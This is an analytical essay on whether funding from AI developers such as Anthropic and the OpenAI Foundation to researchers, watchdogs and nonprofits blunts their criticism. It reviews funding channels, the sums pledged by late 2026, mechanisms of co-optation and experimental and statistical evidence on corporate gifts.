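# Opposition capture: whether AI developers' funding of civil society blunts criticism

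## What opposition capture means and where the money comes from

AI developers, the companies that build frontier AI models, give money and other help to many of the people and organisations that might criticise them. The charge of opposition capture is that this support reduces the criticism developers receive. The charge matters because outside critics are one of the few checks on companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

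Opposition capture occurs when a company's funding or favours make its actual or likely critics less able or less willing to oppose it, whether or not the company intends this. A watchdog with four staff may become less able if it wins a large grant to run training courses and nobody has time any more to read the company's safety reports. Another may still have the time but become less willing because its director worries about next year's renewal. Since the definition leaves out intent, a donor's motives don't settle whether capture has occurred. The test is whether the critic would have said and done more without the money. A group that would have closed without a grant, and that uses the grant to publish even mild criticism, has increased the total amount of criticism. Agreement between donor and recipient does not show capture by itself, because funders often choose groups that already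 think as they do. Funded groups can therefore look friendlier even if none of them changed its view. This selection effect complicates almost every attempt to measure the influence of grants.

"Opposition capture" has no settled academic meaning, and older terms describe much of what it covers. Sociologists call it co-optation when an organisation disarms its challengers by bringing them inside, and movement capture when funders steer a protest movement towards goals the funders prefer. Nonprofit capture usually means that a charity has taken up its corporate donor's cause. "Opposition capture" has the small advantage of naming what may be lost, and it applies to university laboratories and newsrooms as well as pressure groups.

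### How it differs from regulatory capture

In regulatory capture, a much better-studied idea, the captured party is the state. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. They add that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, also focus on government, discussing both industry interference and government complicity.

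Opposition capture and regulatory capture overlap, but each can happen without the other. Wei and colleagues distinguish direct influence on officials from indirect influence through intermediaries such as academics, think tanks and the media. Opposition capture would work through the indirect route, but on their account even indirect capture requires the intermediaries to shift policy. Opposition capture is complete once a critic has gone quiet, whether or not any law changes. An industry can also achieve regulatory capture without opposition capture, by winning a weak law through lobbying while its critics keep protesting.

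Raymond Fisman and four other economists examined American federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016 in a study described by Stanford Social Innovation Review. They found that charities funded by a company tended to send regulators comments resembling the company's own. When the comments were similar, the regulators' discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's position.

For AI, the evidence that industry exerts influence through intermediaries starts with expert opinion. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy specialists, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Academic capture came up in 10 of the 17 interviews and media capture in 7, but most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point. The interviews record specialists' suspicions about this kind of influence, but do not measure how much criticism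 it removes.

### Who receives the money

The likely critics are the researchers, evaluators, advocates, watchdogs and community groups outside the developers who study AI's harms or press for limits on it. This loose field can be called safety-adjacent civil society. Its members differ in the criticisms they could make of a developer and in what they need from one.

Academic researchers need grants and, increasingly, computing power. In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people, according to Observer (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the companies also shape the field's agenda because their own laboratories dominate the leading machine learning conferences.

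Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They need money, and to test a model before its release they also need access that only the developer can give. Advocacy groups and watchdogs depend mainly on money for salaries. They campaign for laws, bring complaints and brief reporters, so a change in their tone would be the easiest to notice.

Community nonprofits are a less obvious case of opposition capture. Most have no history of criticising AI companies, and a grant to a youth club for chatbot lessons may not silence anyone. They become likely critics when a developer's plans affect the people they serve, such as children who use chatbots or households whose electricity bills could rise because of a nearby data centre. The OpenAI Foundation made grants to 208 such groups in 2025.

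Journalists also receive money, usually through intermediaries. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* concerns Tarbell, a centre launched in 2022 that supports reporting on AI. One of its backers is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Semafor's worry is that people hostile to the AI industry are paying for coverage, which is the opposite of the concern about opposition capture. Someone who looked at the founders' investments rather than the funder's cause could suspect opposition capture from the same grant.

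### The channels

Developer-linked money is money from a developer, from a foundation holding its shares, or from its founders, staff or early investors. The most direct channel is a grant from the company itself. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a much larger Public Benefit Fund, which will hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add a further 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

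The fund's legal form affects how much outsiders can see. Anthropic chose a wholly owned limited liability company, which it says lets it move between different forms of giving. A nonprofit foundation would have had to spend at least a set fraction of its endowment each year and make its tax filings public. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University says the drawback of Anthropic's choice is that decisions stay with the company and transparency is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's work and has ruled out using its equity for lobbying or political giving. In October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had decided who would choose the beneficiaries of their wealth-sharing plans, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

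OpenAI's funding for civil society comes mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company and owns 26% of it, so how much the foundation can give depends on how well the company does. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Anna Makanju, the foundation's head of AI for civil society and philanthropy, was previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact. Because the foundation is a nonprofit, though, it has to publish tax filings, which give outsiders a record that Anthropic's fund doesn't have to provide.

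Many more people decide where gifts from founders and employees go. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Other staff have pledged shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, puts the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion. Some of this money will be held for a time in donor-advised funds, where donors give up the money at once and recommend recipients later. The company does not pick those recipients, who may include AI safety groups. This makes it less accurate to treat the gifts as coming from a single donor with a single purpose, although the donors may well share the company's outlook and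 will often still own its stock.

Philanthropy by early investors in AI developers is the oldest large source of funding in this field and the hardest to classify. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, was making grants years before Anthropic existed. It counts as developer-linked because Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes a financial motive for protecting the company, but they may still have a charitable one, depending on what the nonprofit does with the shares.

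In-kind support is help other than cash, such as computing credits, free software, seconded staff or access to models and data. Anthropic's Claude Corps combines several of these. The company pays the programme's members and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each and free credits for its Claude models (Fortune, 2026). For a small charity, the credits and the extra worker could be worth more than the grant, and they tie its daily work to one company's product.

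Political donations are the last source of money on the list, and they fit the charge least well. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, reported in February 2026 that the political committee Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year on allies of lighter regulation. Its backers, who include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, are openly opposing critics rather than capturing them. Anthropic's gifts went to Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards and so could criticize any developer, including Anthropic. The money was not for candidates, despite the headline on Birnbaum's article. Anthropic (2026) puts its total support at $40 million and says that the group may not use it to influence elections, although a restricted gift can free other income for that purpose. Anthropic is thus paying for a campaign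 to regulate its own industry. It could be sincerely supporting the opposition, trying to shape its demands, or doing some of each.

### The sums at the end of 2026

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money went to the business. The charitable sums are a mixture of grants, promises and share values, which newspapers often add together. A share value is the number of shares multiplied by a price, and no charity can spend it until somebody sells the shares. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, another Associated Press report, gives both OpenAI's promises and its much smaller past giving.

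| Source of money | Sum | Date | Status | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI | About $130 billion | October 2025 | Paper valuation | The New Indian Express |
| OpenAI Foundation's long-term commitment | $25 billion, no time frame | October 2025 | Pledged | WTOP |
| OpenAI Foundation's giving in 2026 | At least $1 billion | March 2026 | Pledged | Observer |
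| OpenAI Foundation's community grants | $40.5 million | December 2025 | Awarded | WTOP |
| Anthropic as a listed company | $1.5 trillion | November 2026 | Market valuation, not charitable money | KSL |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares | About $80 billion at $95 a share | Late 2026 | Shares committed, paper valuation | UA.News |
| Anthropic co-founders' 80% pledges | $112 billion at the offer price | November 2026 | Pledged, paper valuation | KSL |
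| Coefficient Giving, all causes | More than $8 billion | 2014 to 2026 | Grants directed | KSL |

The valuations change quickly. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's share price reached $114.99 before falling to around $95. The Public Benefit Fund holds nearly 850 million shares, so its stake was worth some $27 billion more at the day's high than at the offer price. That difference is more than three times everything Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The figure for OpenAI is a year old. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the company's latest valuation in June as $730 billion, at which a 26% stake would be worth about $190 billion if new share issues had not diluted it.

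Actual giving has been far smaller. OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, and its pledge for 2026 is more than a hundred times that. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. However, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors already included a non-cash expense connected with the coming donations.

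Most of this money will also go to people who were never going to criticise an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation has named health as a major focus, and Coefficient Giving's $8 billion covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. But organisations that scrutinise AI are few and cheap to run by comparison. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) reported that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI in October 2025, a five-year, $500 million programme to steer AI towards the public interest. At the offer price, 0.5% of the Anthropic founders' pledge would exceed that budget. Developer-linked donors could therefore become the main funders of their own critics even if they gave this work only a small share of their money.

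### What the evidence has to settle

Large sums create an opportunity for influence, but anyone alleging capture still has to show an effect. The money could change what groups say. Showing this requires comparing a group's statements with those it would have made without the funding, and ruling out the selection effect. The money could also change which groups thrive, with friendlier organisations hiring staff and harsher ones closing even if none of them changed its opinions. Wolfolds warns of a related drift, in which nonprofits tend to reorient their programmes towards wherever the money is.

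Funding from AI developers may also affect how the public hears civil society groups. Even if a watchdog criticises its funder as sharply as before, readers may dismiss its criticism as a performance or its praise as paid for. The company may gain credit just for funding respected critics.

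## The ways a grant could weaken criticism

A grant could reduce criticism, or its effect, even if nobody makes a deal or changes their opinion. People who allege opposition capture often picture a company paying a critic to keep quiet, which can also happen. Each route leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy. For example, a ban on gagging clauses would not stop a critic from softening a report to please a donor who never asked for it.

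### Bargains and self-censorship

The crudest mechanism is an explicit bargain, in which a company gives money on condition that a group supports it or at least keeps quiet. In 2014 the Florida conference of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, sent state regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of Florida Power and Light, a utility and donor that wanted weaker energy-efficiency goals. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of federal rulemaking, quotes the conference's director as saying later that "if we wanted the money, we had to" support the utilities.

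Admissions like this are rare, so the best evidence of a bargain is usually a contract, an email or a draft the donor wrote. In 2019 the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, examined testimony in which several grantees backed a bailout of FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt Ohio power company. Metadata showed that a lobbyist for the company had created every file.

Bargains for silence are harder to find because there is no text to examine. The charity Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states, then stopped in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The timing is suspicious, but charities also change their priorities for other reasons. Studying many groups at once can help get around this problem. *Hall of Mirrors* (2018), the working paper by Bertrand and colleagues behind the article, tested for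 "hush money" by checking whether groups that regularly comment on an agency's rules become less likely to comment when a donor has a stake in the outcome. They became more likely to comment, which suggests that paid silence is the rarer problem but does not rule it out.

A director who hopes to renew a grant may self-censor without any offer from the donor, by guessing what the donor would dislike and leaving it out. The guess may well be right. Peabody Coal, a frequent donor to the NAACP's branch in St. Louis, cut it off after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, when the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Philip Morris's funding for the national YWCA also ended after the YWCA signed a public letter critical of tobacco marketing. Other grantees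 can learn from such cases that criticism may end their funding, even if no donor threatens them.

Because the donor makes no demand, its emails would contain no evidence of self-censorship. The evidence would have to come from inside the group, for example from drafts whose criticism was removed before publication or from staff who speak anonymously. Timing could also help, since a group that censors itself should be most careful in the months before a renewal decision and speak more freely once the funding is secure or has ended for good.

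### Paying only the friendly groups

A company can fund people who already agree with it instead of trying to change anyone's mind. The Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, wrote a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its 1994 grants. For a $15,000 grant to a marine research station in Bermuda, that paragraph described one scientist's findings as "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities".

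Political scientists Hall and Deardorff make a similar argument about lobbying. They argue that lobbyists mostly give information and labour to legislators who already share their aims, which helps those legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. The legislators then look as if they are working for the lobby when they are pursuing their own goals. The selection effect can make a funded charity look captured in the same way. Reading what the charity said before its first grant is an obvious check. If it was just as friendly to the funder then, the funding didn't cause its friendliness.

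Selective funding can reduce the influence of a company's critics. On its own, it leaves them as able and willing to speak as before, so it is not opposition capture as defined here. A working paper by Bertrand and colleagues models how this can happen. Commenting on a rule takes a group time and money, so a regulator can treat a comment as a sign of how much the group cares. If a company covers the cost for friendly groups only, more of them comment. A regulator who doesn't know about the grants mistakes the extra comments for extra support, and so misjudges the balance of opinion even though every group has said what it believes.

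Suppose ten groups have a view on a proposed AI law, with four favouring a developer's position and six opposing it. Each can afford to speak half the time, so on average two friendly groups and three critics speak. If the developer funds the four friendly groups so that they always speak, the average becomes four to three in its favour. If instead two of the critics fall silent and the other groups still speak half the time, the average is two to two.

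| Situation | Friendly voices expected | Critical voices expected | Chance that friendly voices outnumber critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 2 | 3 | 17% |
| Company funds the four friendly groups | 4 | 3 | 66% |
| Two of the six critics fall silent | 2 | 2 | 36% |
| Company funds all ten groups | 4 | 6 | 0% |

In this example, funding four friendly groups helps the developer more than silencing a third of its critics. It is also harder to detect, because a researcher who counted only critical statements would expect three both before and after the grants, and would conclude that nothing had changed. The harm comes from the company funding groups selectively. If all ten groups received enough money to speak, the regulator would hear from twice as many as before and learn how opinion is truly divided.

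Disclosure works better against this mechanism than against critics' silence. A regulator who knew about the four grants could give each funded voice half weight, since those groups would have spoken only half the time without the money. That would bring the count back to two against three. The regulator can't make a similar correction for missing critics without knowing who they are. In ProMarket, the economists reject a ban on such gifts as impractical and possibly undesirable, but say regulators should at least know about the financial ties. Some companies see value in keeping those ties secret. In a leaked email about funding advocates for its products, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background".

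All this assumes that officials pay attention to who is speaking as well as to the arguments, and legislators seem to. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* describes a study by the political scientist Geoff Lorenz of 13,000 organisations' positions on 4,700 bills in Congress. The variety of a bill's supporters compared with its opponents was the best predictor of whether a committee took it up, better than the number of groups involved or the money they spent. An AI developer may therefore gain more from the support of one children's charity than from that of another trade association.

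### Changing what critics work on

A grant for one topic takes staff time away from others, so a group can stop acting on some of its opinions without changing them. Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) makes the best-documented historical argument for this mechanism, which she calls movement capture. She studies the NAACP, which began a national campaign against lynching and mob violence in 1916, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation that Charles Garland endowed in 1922.

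Garland told the fund's directors not to control the groups they supported. Its first grants to the NAACP paid for publicity for an anti-lynching bill. But in May 1929 the directors stopped taking applications and decided to design projects themselves. One of their committees proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for a legal campaign, including $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in the budget. In 1930 the board voted six to five for a $100,000 plan that covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing, but not lynching. The Depression then shrank the fund's investments, and the NAACP concentrated what remained of the grant on schools. That work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation.

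Francis read and coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence was the leading subject every year until 1931, when education began a sharp rise. She also found letters in which Walter White of the NAACP stalled, asked the Garland Fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, to say exactly what he wanted, and eventually sent a memorandum "drafted along the lines which you suggested". White was in a weak position to refuse, because no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had supported the NAACP before the fund did. Francis expects funders to have the most power when an organisation is young or short of money and has few other donors to approach.

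The older view, which Francis associates with the legal historian Mark Tushnet, is that White's memorandum was the NAACP's own plan and the campaign was a collaboration. Some of her evidence is consistent with this. James Weldon Johnson, one of the NAACP's leaders, sat on the fund's board and on the committee that drew up the plan. In 1924 he had suggested help with unequal school funding, though as the last of five recommendations. When the money could no longer cover two subjects, the NAACP's own lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, chose education over transport. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal anti-lynching law during the 1930s. Still, White's letters make it hard to believe that he would have written the same plan if the money had come as an unrestricted grant, which a recipient may spend on any lawful part of its work. It is much less certain how far the fund explains the NAACP's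 priorities over the following decades.

The NAACP was not campaigning against the Garland Fund, so this was not opposition capture, but the fund changed the NAACP's programme despite being sympathetic. An AI developer that sincerely wanted to help a watchdog could likewise change its work by paying for a study of chatbots in schools, if that left the watchdog with nobody to examine the developer's own models. The change would show in the watchdog's work plans and staff hours from before and after the grant, even if its published opinions stayed the same.

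### Advisory seats and divided movements

Companies can also co-opt critics by offering them seats on advisory boards. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. In what he called formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders a public role and some of the responsibility but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to outsiders strong enough to threaten it, usually without saying so.

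The TVA used local farmers' associations to give its work a democratic form. It also ran its agricultural programme through the region's land-grant colleges, which had close ties to established farming interests. Absorbing these possible opponents protected the agency but also pushed it away from some of its early aims, including public ownership of a wide strip of land around its reservoirs.

A critic who joins an AI developer's advisory board may or may not gain influence over the company's decisions. The division of seats is one clue. The Garland Fund oversaw its NAACP grant through a joint committee with three members from the fund and two from the NAACP, so the fund's members could outvote the NAACP's. Confidentiality rules also matter, because an adviser who learns about a danger under a secrecy agreement may be less free to warn people than an outsider who only suspects it. Two useful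 tests of such a board are whether the company ever changed a decision on its advice and whether members criticised the company less in public after joining. An adviser who privately persuades a developer to delay a dangerous model may achieve more than a year of press releases would, but the public loses a critic if the adviser goes quiet and the company changes nothing.

Money can also separate moderate critics from radical ones. In the 1920s wealthy donors avoided the NAACP because they thought it too radical, while the National Urban League, which had closer ties to business, received money from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie. Francis also cites Robert Allen's argument that the Ford Foundation later used grants to move the Congress of Racial Equality from black power towards black capitalism. AI groups might split between those that want compulsory testing and those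 that want to stop the training of more powerful models. If developers fund only the first camp, its members may avoid joint campaigns with the second, and officials may come to see compulsory testing as the strongest demand a reasonable group could make.

If grants strengthen moderate groups relative to radical ones, no single group's record would show it, since the moderates may be saying what they always said. The signs would appear across the field, such as moderates no longer signing joint letters, or radical groups shrinking while moderate ones hire. Even then, the company might not benefit. Sociologists have described a radical flank effect, in which the presence of radicals makes officials more willing to deal with moderates, and well-funded moderates are better able to take advantage of this.

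### Goodwill

Visible gifts may weaken criticism by influencing the audience instead of the critic. A reader who knows that a company pays for science lessons and medical research may be slower to believe a watchdog that calls the company reckless. The addiction researcher Harry Lando wrote in 1991 that the tobacco industry had bought "innocence by association" through its support for sport, the arts, women's groups and minority organisations. He thought it had also bought the silence of some of these groups, so one gift can influence both the audience and the critic.

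Companies seem to give with their reputations in mind. Werbel and Wortman, in *Strategic Philanthropy*, studied 163 corporate foundations and found that companies gave more after negative media coverage, both in total and to education. The study doesn't show whether the giving won over the public. An experiment could test that by showing two groups the same criticism of a developer and telling only one group about the developer's donations. If that group believed the criticism less, the donations would have weakened it without changing what the critic said. The opposite could also happen, because some people will take a large donation after a scandal as a sign of guilt.

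### The case that money strengthens criticism

The rival theory is that a developer's grant can strengthen criticism, because criticism is expensive. Testing a frontier AI model takes specialists and computing power, and even a short comment on a draft law takes several days of work. Groups without money mostly produce no criticism at all. A grant from a developer can pay for the first competent scrutiny of a problem, and some of that scrutiny will fall on the developer. On this theory, refusing the money weakens the opposition, because the companies will keep their own experts and lobbyists whatever their critics decide.

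This reply is right about capacity, but a group can publish more criticism overall and still stop criticizing its funder. Suppose a watchdog publishes four critical reports a year, two of them about a particular developer. After a grant from that developer, it publishes ten a year, none of them about the developer. A fair test of the capacity argument therefore has to count criticism of the funder separately from criticism of everyone else.

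Donors and recipients may also simply agree, since a developer's staff may want safety rules for the same reasons as the groups they support. Agreement is a strong explanation when a group's views have stayed the same for years, but a weaker one when they change suddenly. Bertrand and colleagues found that a company's comments and a grantee's were more alike just after a donation than at other times for the same pair. Agreement could account for this pattern only if companies timed their gifts to the moments when the two agreed.

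A company may also have a selfish reason to pay for real scrutiny. Outsiders have little reason to believe a developer's promise to test its AI models carefully, but the promise becomes more credible if the company funds an evaluator that is free to publish bad results, much as companies pay auditors to check their accounts. This only works if the evaluator can hurt the company, so a developer that wants the credibility should be willing to give up control. It could commit the money for several years with no right to withdraw it, and let the evaluator publish without approval, since outsiders have less reason to trust the evaluator if the developer can block its results.

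Finally, influence can run from the movement to the company. The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for fair access to credit, received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010. The following year both organisations objected to a proposed federal rule on mortgage lending. Debra Gore-Mann, Greenlining's chief executive, told Chicago Booth that the institute sees banks' comments that resemble its recommendations as evidence that its advocacy worked. She also said that funding had never affected its positions. A grantee could be expected to say this, but her explanation is possible, and the similarity between two comments doesn't show who persuaded whom. The same problem arises with Anthropic, where staff who came from the AI safety movement can now fund it. Dated statements from before the first grant would at least show which side held the view first.

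## Experiments and statistics on gifts and corporate grants outside AI

Donors usually choose whom to fund, so it is hard to tell whether their gifts change behaviour. An experiment can avoid this selection effect by controlling who meets whom. *You Owe Me* (2017), by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, tested whether people return a small favour when somebody else bears the cost. The subjects were 740 students in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017).

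### A favour at someone else's expense

Each game had two producers, a decision-maker and a client. Each producer offered a product, and the decision-maker chose one for the client. The products were lotteries, such as an even chance of winning 5 or 11 points, and the client kept the winnings. The decision-maker earned 20 points whichever product she chose, and the experimenters told her to serve the client's interests. The producer she chose earned 16 points, and the other earned nothing. Before she chose, one producer received an extra point, which he could keep or give to her. If he gave it, the experimenters doubled it.

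The rules removed the usual practical reasons for repaying a gift. The producer had to decide whether to give before he saw the products, so his gift carried no information about quality. Players met new, anonymous partners in each round, and the producers never found out which product the decision-maker had picked, so she couldn't earn further gifts by choosing a giver's product.

Many decision-makers favoured the giver anyway. In the first version of the study, with 356 students, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) found that decision-makers picked what the client would have wanted 92% of the time when gifts were impossible. After a gift, they chose the giver's product in 68% of cases, against 34% when gifts were impossible. They chose it almost half the time even in some rounds where it was so much worse that no rational buyer would have wanted it.

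The effect was smaller in the published version. The table gives Malmendier and Schmidt's estimates from that version, all compared with games in which gifts were impossible.

| Situation | Change in the chance of choosing the possible giver's product |
|---|---|
| Producer gives a gift | +28.9 percentage points |
| Producer could give a gift but keeps it | −15.1 |
| Producer gives a gift, and the decision-maker is buying for herself | +18.7 |
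| Producer gives a gift, and the client learns of it | +22.3 |
| Producer gives a larger gift | +15.9 |
| Producer gives a gift, and the client shares profits with the decision-maker | +24.6 |
| Producer gives a gift, and the client could share profits but does not | +38.8 |

Decision-makers favored gift-givers more readily when spending the client's money than when spending their own. When they were buying for themselves and the giver's product was much worse, the gift's effect disappeared. A watchdog that goes easy on a donor is similar to a decision-maker buying for a client, because the public bears most of the harm.

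Malmendier and Schmidt explain this with a simple model. The decision-maker cares about her own payoff and, to a lesser degree, about everyone else's. A gift multiplies the weight she puts on the giver's payoff by a factor *k*. If she chooses his product, he gains 16 points, the other producer loses 16, and the client loses the difference in quality, Δ. She therefore favours the giver if *k* is greater than 1 + Δ/16. For a product six points worse, *k* has to exceed 1.375, so a gift that makes her care 40% more about the giver is enough. If she is buying for herself, she bears the loss in quality herself, and the threshold becomes 1 + Δ/(16α), where α is the weight she normally puts on other people. If she cares a quarter as much about others as about herself, *k* has to exceed 2.5 for the same product.

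In the first version of the study, almost all the decision-makers said that the producer wanted to influence them, and few thought he was just being nice. They estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted 64% of the time, which was almost exactly right, though they thought other decision-makers had done worse. Being aware of the influence is therefore a weak defence against it, and a director who understands why a company is being generous may still feel that she owes it something.

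The usual remedies did little. Letting the client see the gift and the choice lowered the effect from 28.9 points to 22.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Limits on the size of gifts could be counterproductive, since larger gifts had less effect than small ones, although the evidence for this is weak. In the model, gratitude depends on how far a gift exceeds expectations. In the first version, 92% of producers gave the large gift and 71% gave the small one, so the large gift was less of a surprise. The large gift may also have looked more like a bribe, which some people resist. Schmidt told the American Economic Association that gifts should be abolished in certain domains.

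Profit-sharing worked better where the stakes were highest. When the giver's product was six points worse, a gift raised its chances of being chosen by only 1.5 percentage points if the client had offered the decision-maker a share of the profits. The increase was 56 percentage points if the client could have offered a share but didn't. Decision-makers seem to have punished clients who chose not to share. For a watchdog, the closest equivalent to profit-sharing is probably income from members who want it to be tough.

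The drop of 15.1 points when a producer kept the gift accounted for about a third of the difference between receiving a gift and being refused one. If a study of real grants found that groups a developer funded were friendlier to it than groups it turned down, some of that gap could likewise come from resentment among the rejected groups. Groups that never expected any money would make a better comparison.

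The participants were students playing for small sums, with no opinions about the products and no public reputation to protect. People who work for a watchdog usually have strong convictions about its subject, which may make them harder to sway. They may also depend on a grant for their salaries, and the experiment was designed to exclude that kind of dependence.

### How disclosure changes advice

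In the Munich games that produced the 22.3-point figure, the client learned of the gift but could not act on it. Disclosure is normally meant to help people discount biased advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it does, by having subjects estimate how much money was in jars of coins. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, the estimators saw each jar from a distance for ten seconds, while advisers examined it up close and told them what they thought it was worth. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but the advisers earned more when the estimators guessed high. Only some of the estimators knew about this conflict of interest.

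The estimators who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who didn't, so the disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues give two reasons. People discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias. Advisers also exaggerate more after a disclosure, partly to offset the discount they expect and partly because they feel the audience has had fair warning. Suppose an adviser would have valued a jar at $20 without disclosure but says $25 with it. If the estimator then takes off $3, she guesses $22, which is further from the truth than the $20 she would have accepted without the disclosure.

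In his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain writes that for disclosure to work, people would have to estimate how far a conflict of interest had influenced the advice and then correct for it. Both steps are difficult. People's estimates tend to move towards a figure they have heard, even if they know it is irrelevant. Many people also accept that doctors in general respond to conflicts of interest but cannot imagine that their own doctor does. Cain adds that an adviser who reveals a personal interest may put pressure on the audience to satisfy it, and that compulsory disclosure can push advisers into arrangements that fall just outside the rules.

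Later research has not settled how general the problem is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both reasons for exaggeration in further experiments. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find benefits from disclosure, but argue that those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the argument is relevant to research grants, where bias is seldom deliberate and readers rarely catch anyone lying.

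A think tank that names a developer among its funders gives readers useful information, but they still have to guess how much the money changed. In the earlier ten-group example, giving subsidised comments half weight was right only because the example specified how often each group would have spoken without a grant, which a real official wouldn't know. Don Moore, one of the three researchers behind the coin-jar study, concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that the conflicts themselves are the real problem and that policy should try harder to eliminate them.

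### Grants and comments on federal rules

The best statistical evidence on corporate grants comes from American rulemaking. Federal agencies have to publish proposed rules, invite comments and consider them before issuing a final version. Company foundations have to list their grants of more than $5,000 in tax filings. For 2003 to 2016, Bertrand and colleagues matched nearly a million comments from organisations with grants by the foundations of large American companies. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one grant and commented on at least one rule.

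Companies give to groups in their own field, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded groups would mislead. A drug company's foundation is likely to support medical charities, and both the company and the charities will comment on rules about medicine whether or not money changes hands. Bertrand and colleagues therefore use firm-grantee fixed effects, which compare each pair of company and nonprofit only with itself at other times. If a pair always tends to comment on the same rules, that tendency cancels out, and the estimate measures whether they do so more often than usual around the time of a grant.

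A nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it a grant that year or the year before. On average, 175 of every 100,000 possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in a given year. Such a grant was associated with another 133 per 100,000, an increase of 76%. The increase was 46% under stricter controls, which also allow for years when a company or nonprofit was unusually active. Under those controls, grants made the year after a comment had no such association, which counts against the idea that companies were mainly rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

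When pairs are not compared with themselves over time, a recent grant is associated with an extra 1,167 shared comments per 100,000 pair-years, almost nine times the within-pair estimate. Most of the raw association between money and joint activity therefore reflects lasting differences between pairs, such as shared interests. But the within-pair comparison can miss some influence. If a company funds a group every year and the group supports it every year, the fixed effect absorbs the whole relationship, including any part the money caused.

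Bertrand and colleagues also measured how similar the company's comment was to the nonprofit's, using a numerical summary of each comment's vocabulary that gave more weight to unusual words. After a recent grant, the same pair's comments were more alike by 6% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much such scores vary. This shift is small and significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers accept. A comparison of similar companies, nonprofits and agencies gave 3%, also significant only at the 10% level.

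Similar words can express opposite opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared how negative the comments were. They found no consistent association between recent grants and agreement in tone. They take this as evidence that grantees were not using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. That seems fair, but the test doesn't show that grants brought grantees' opinions closer to the company's.

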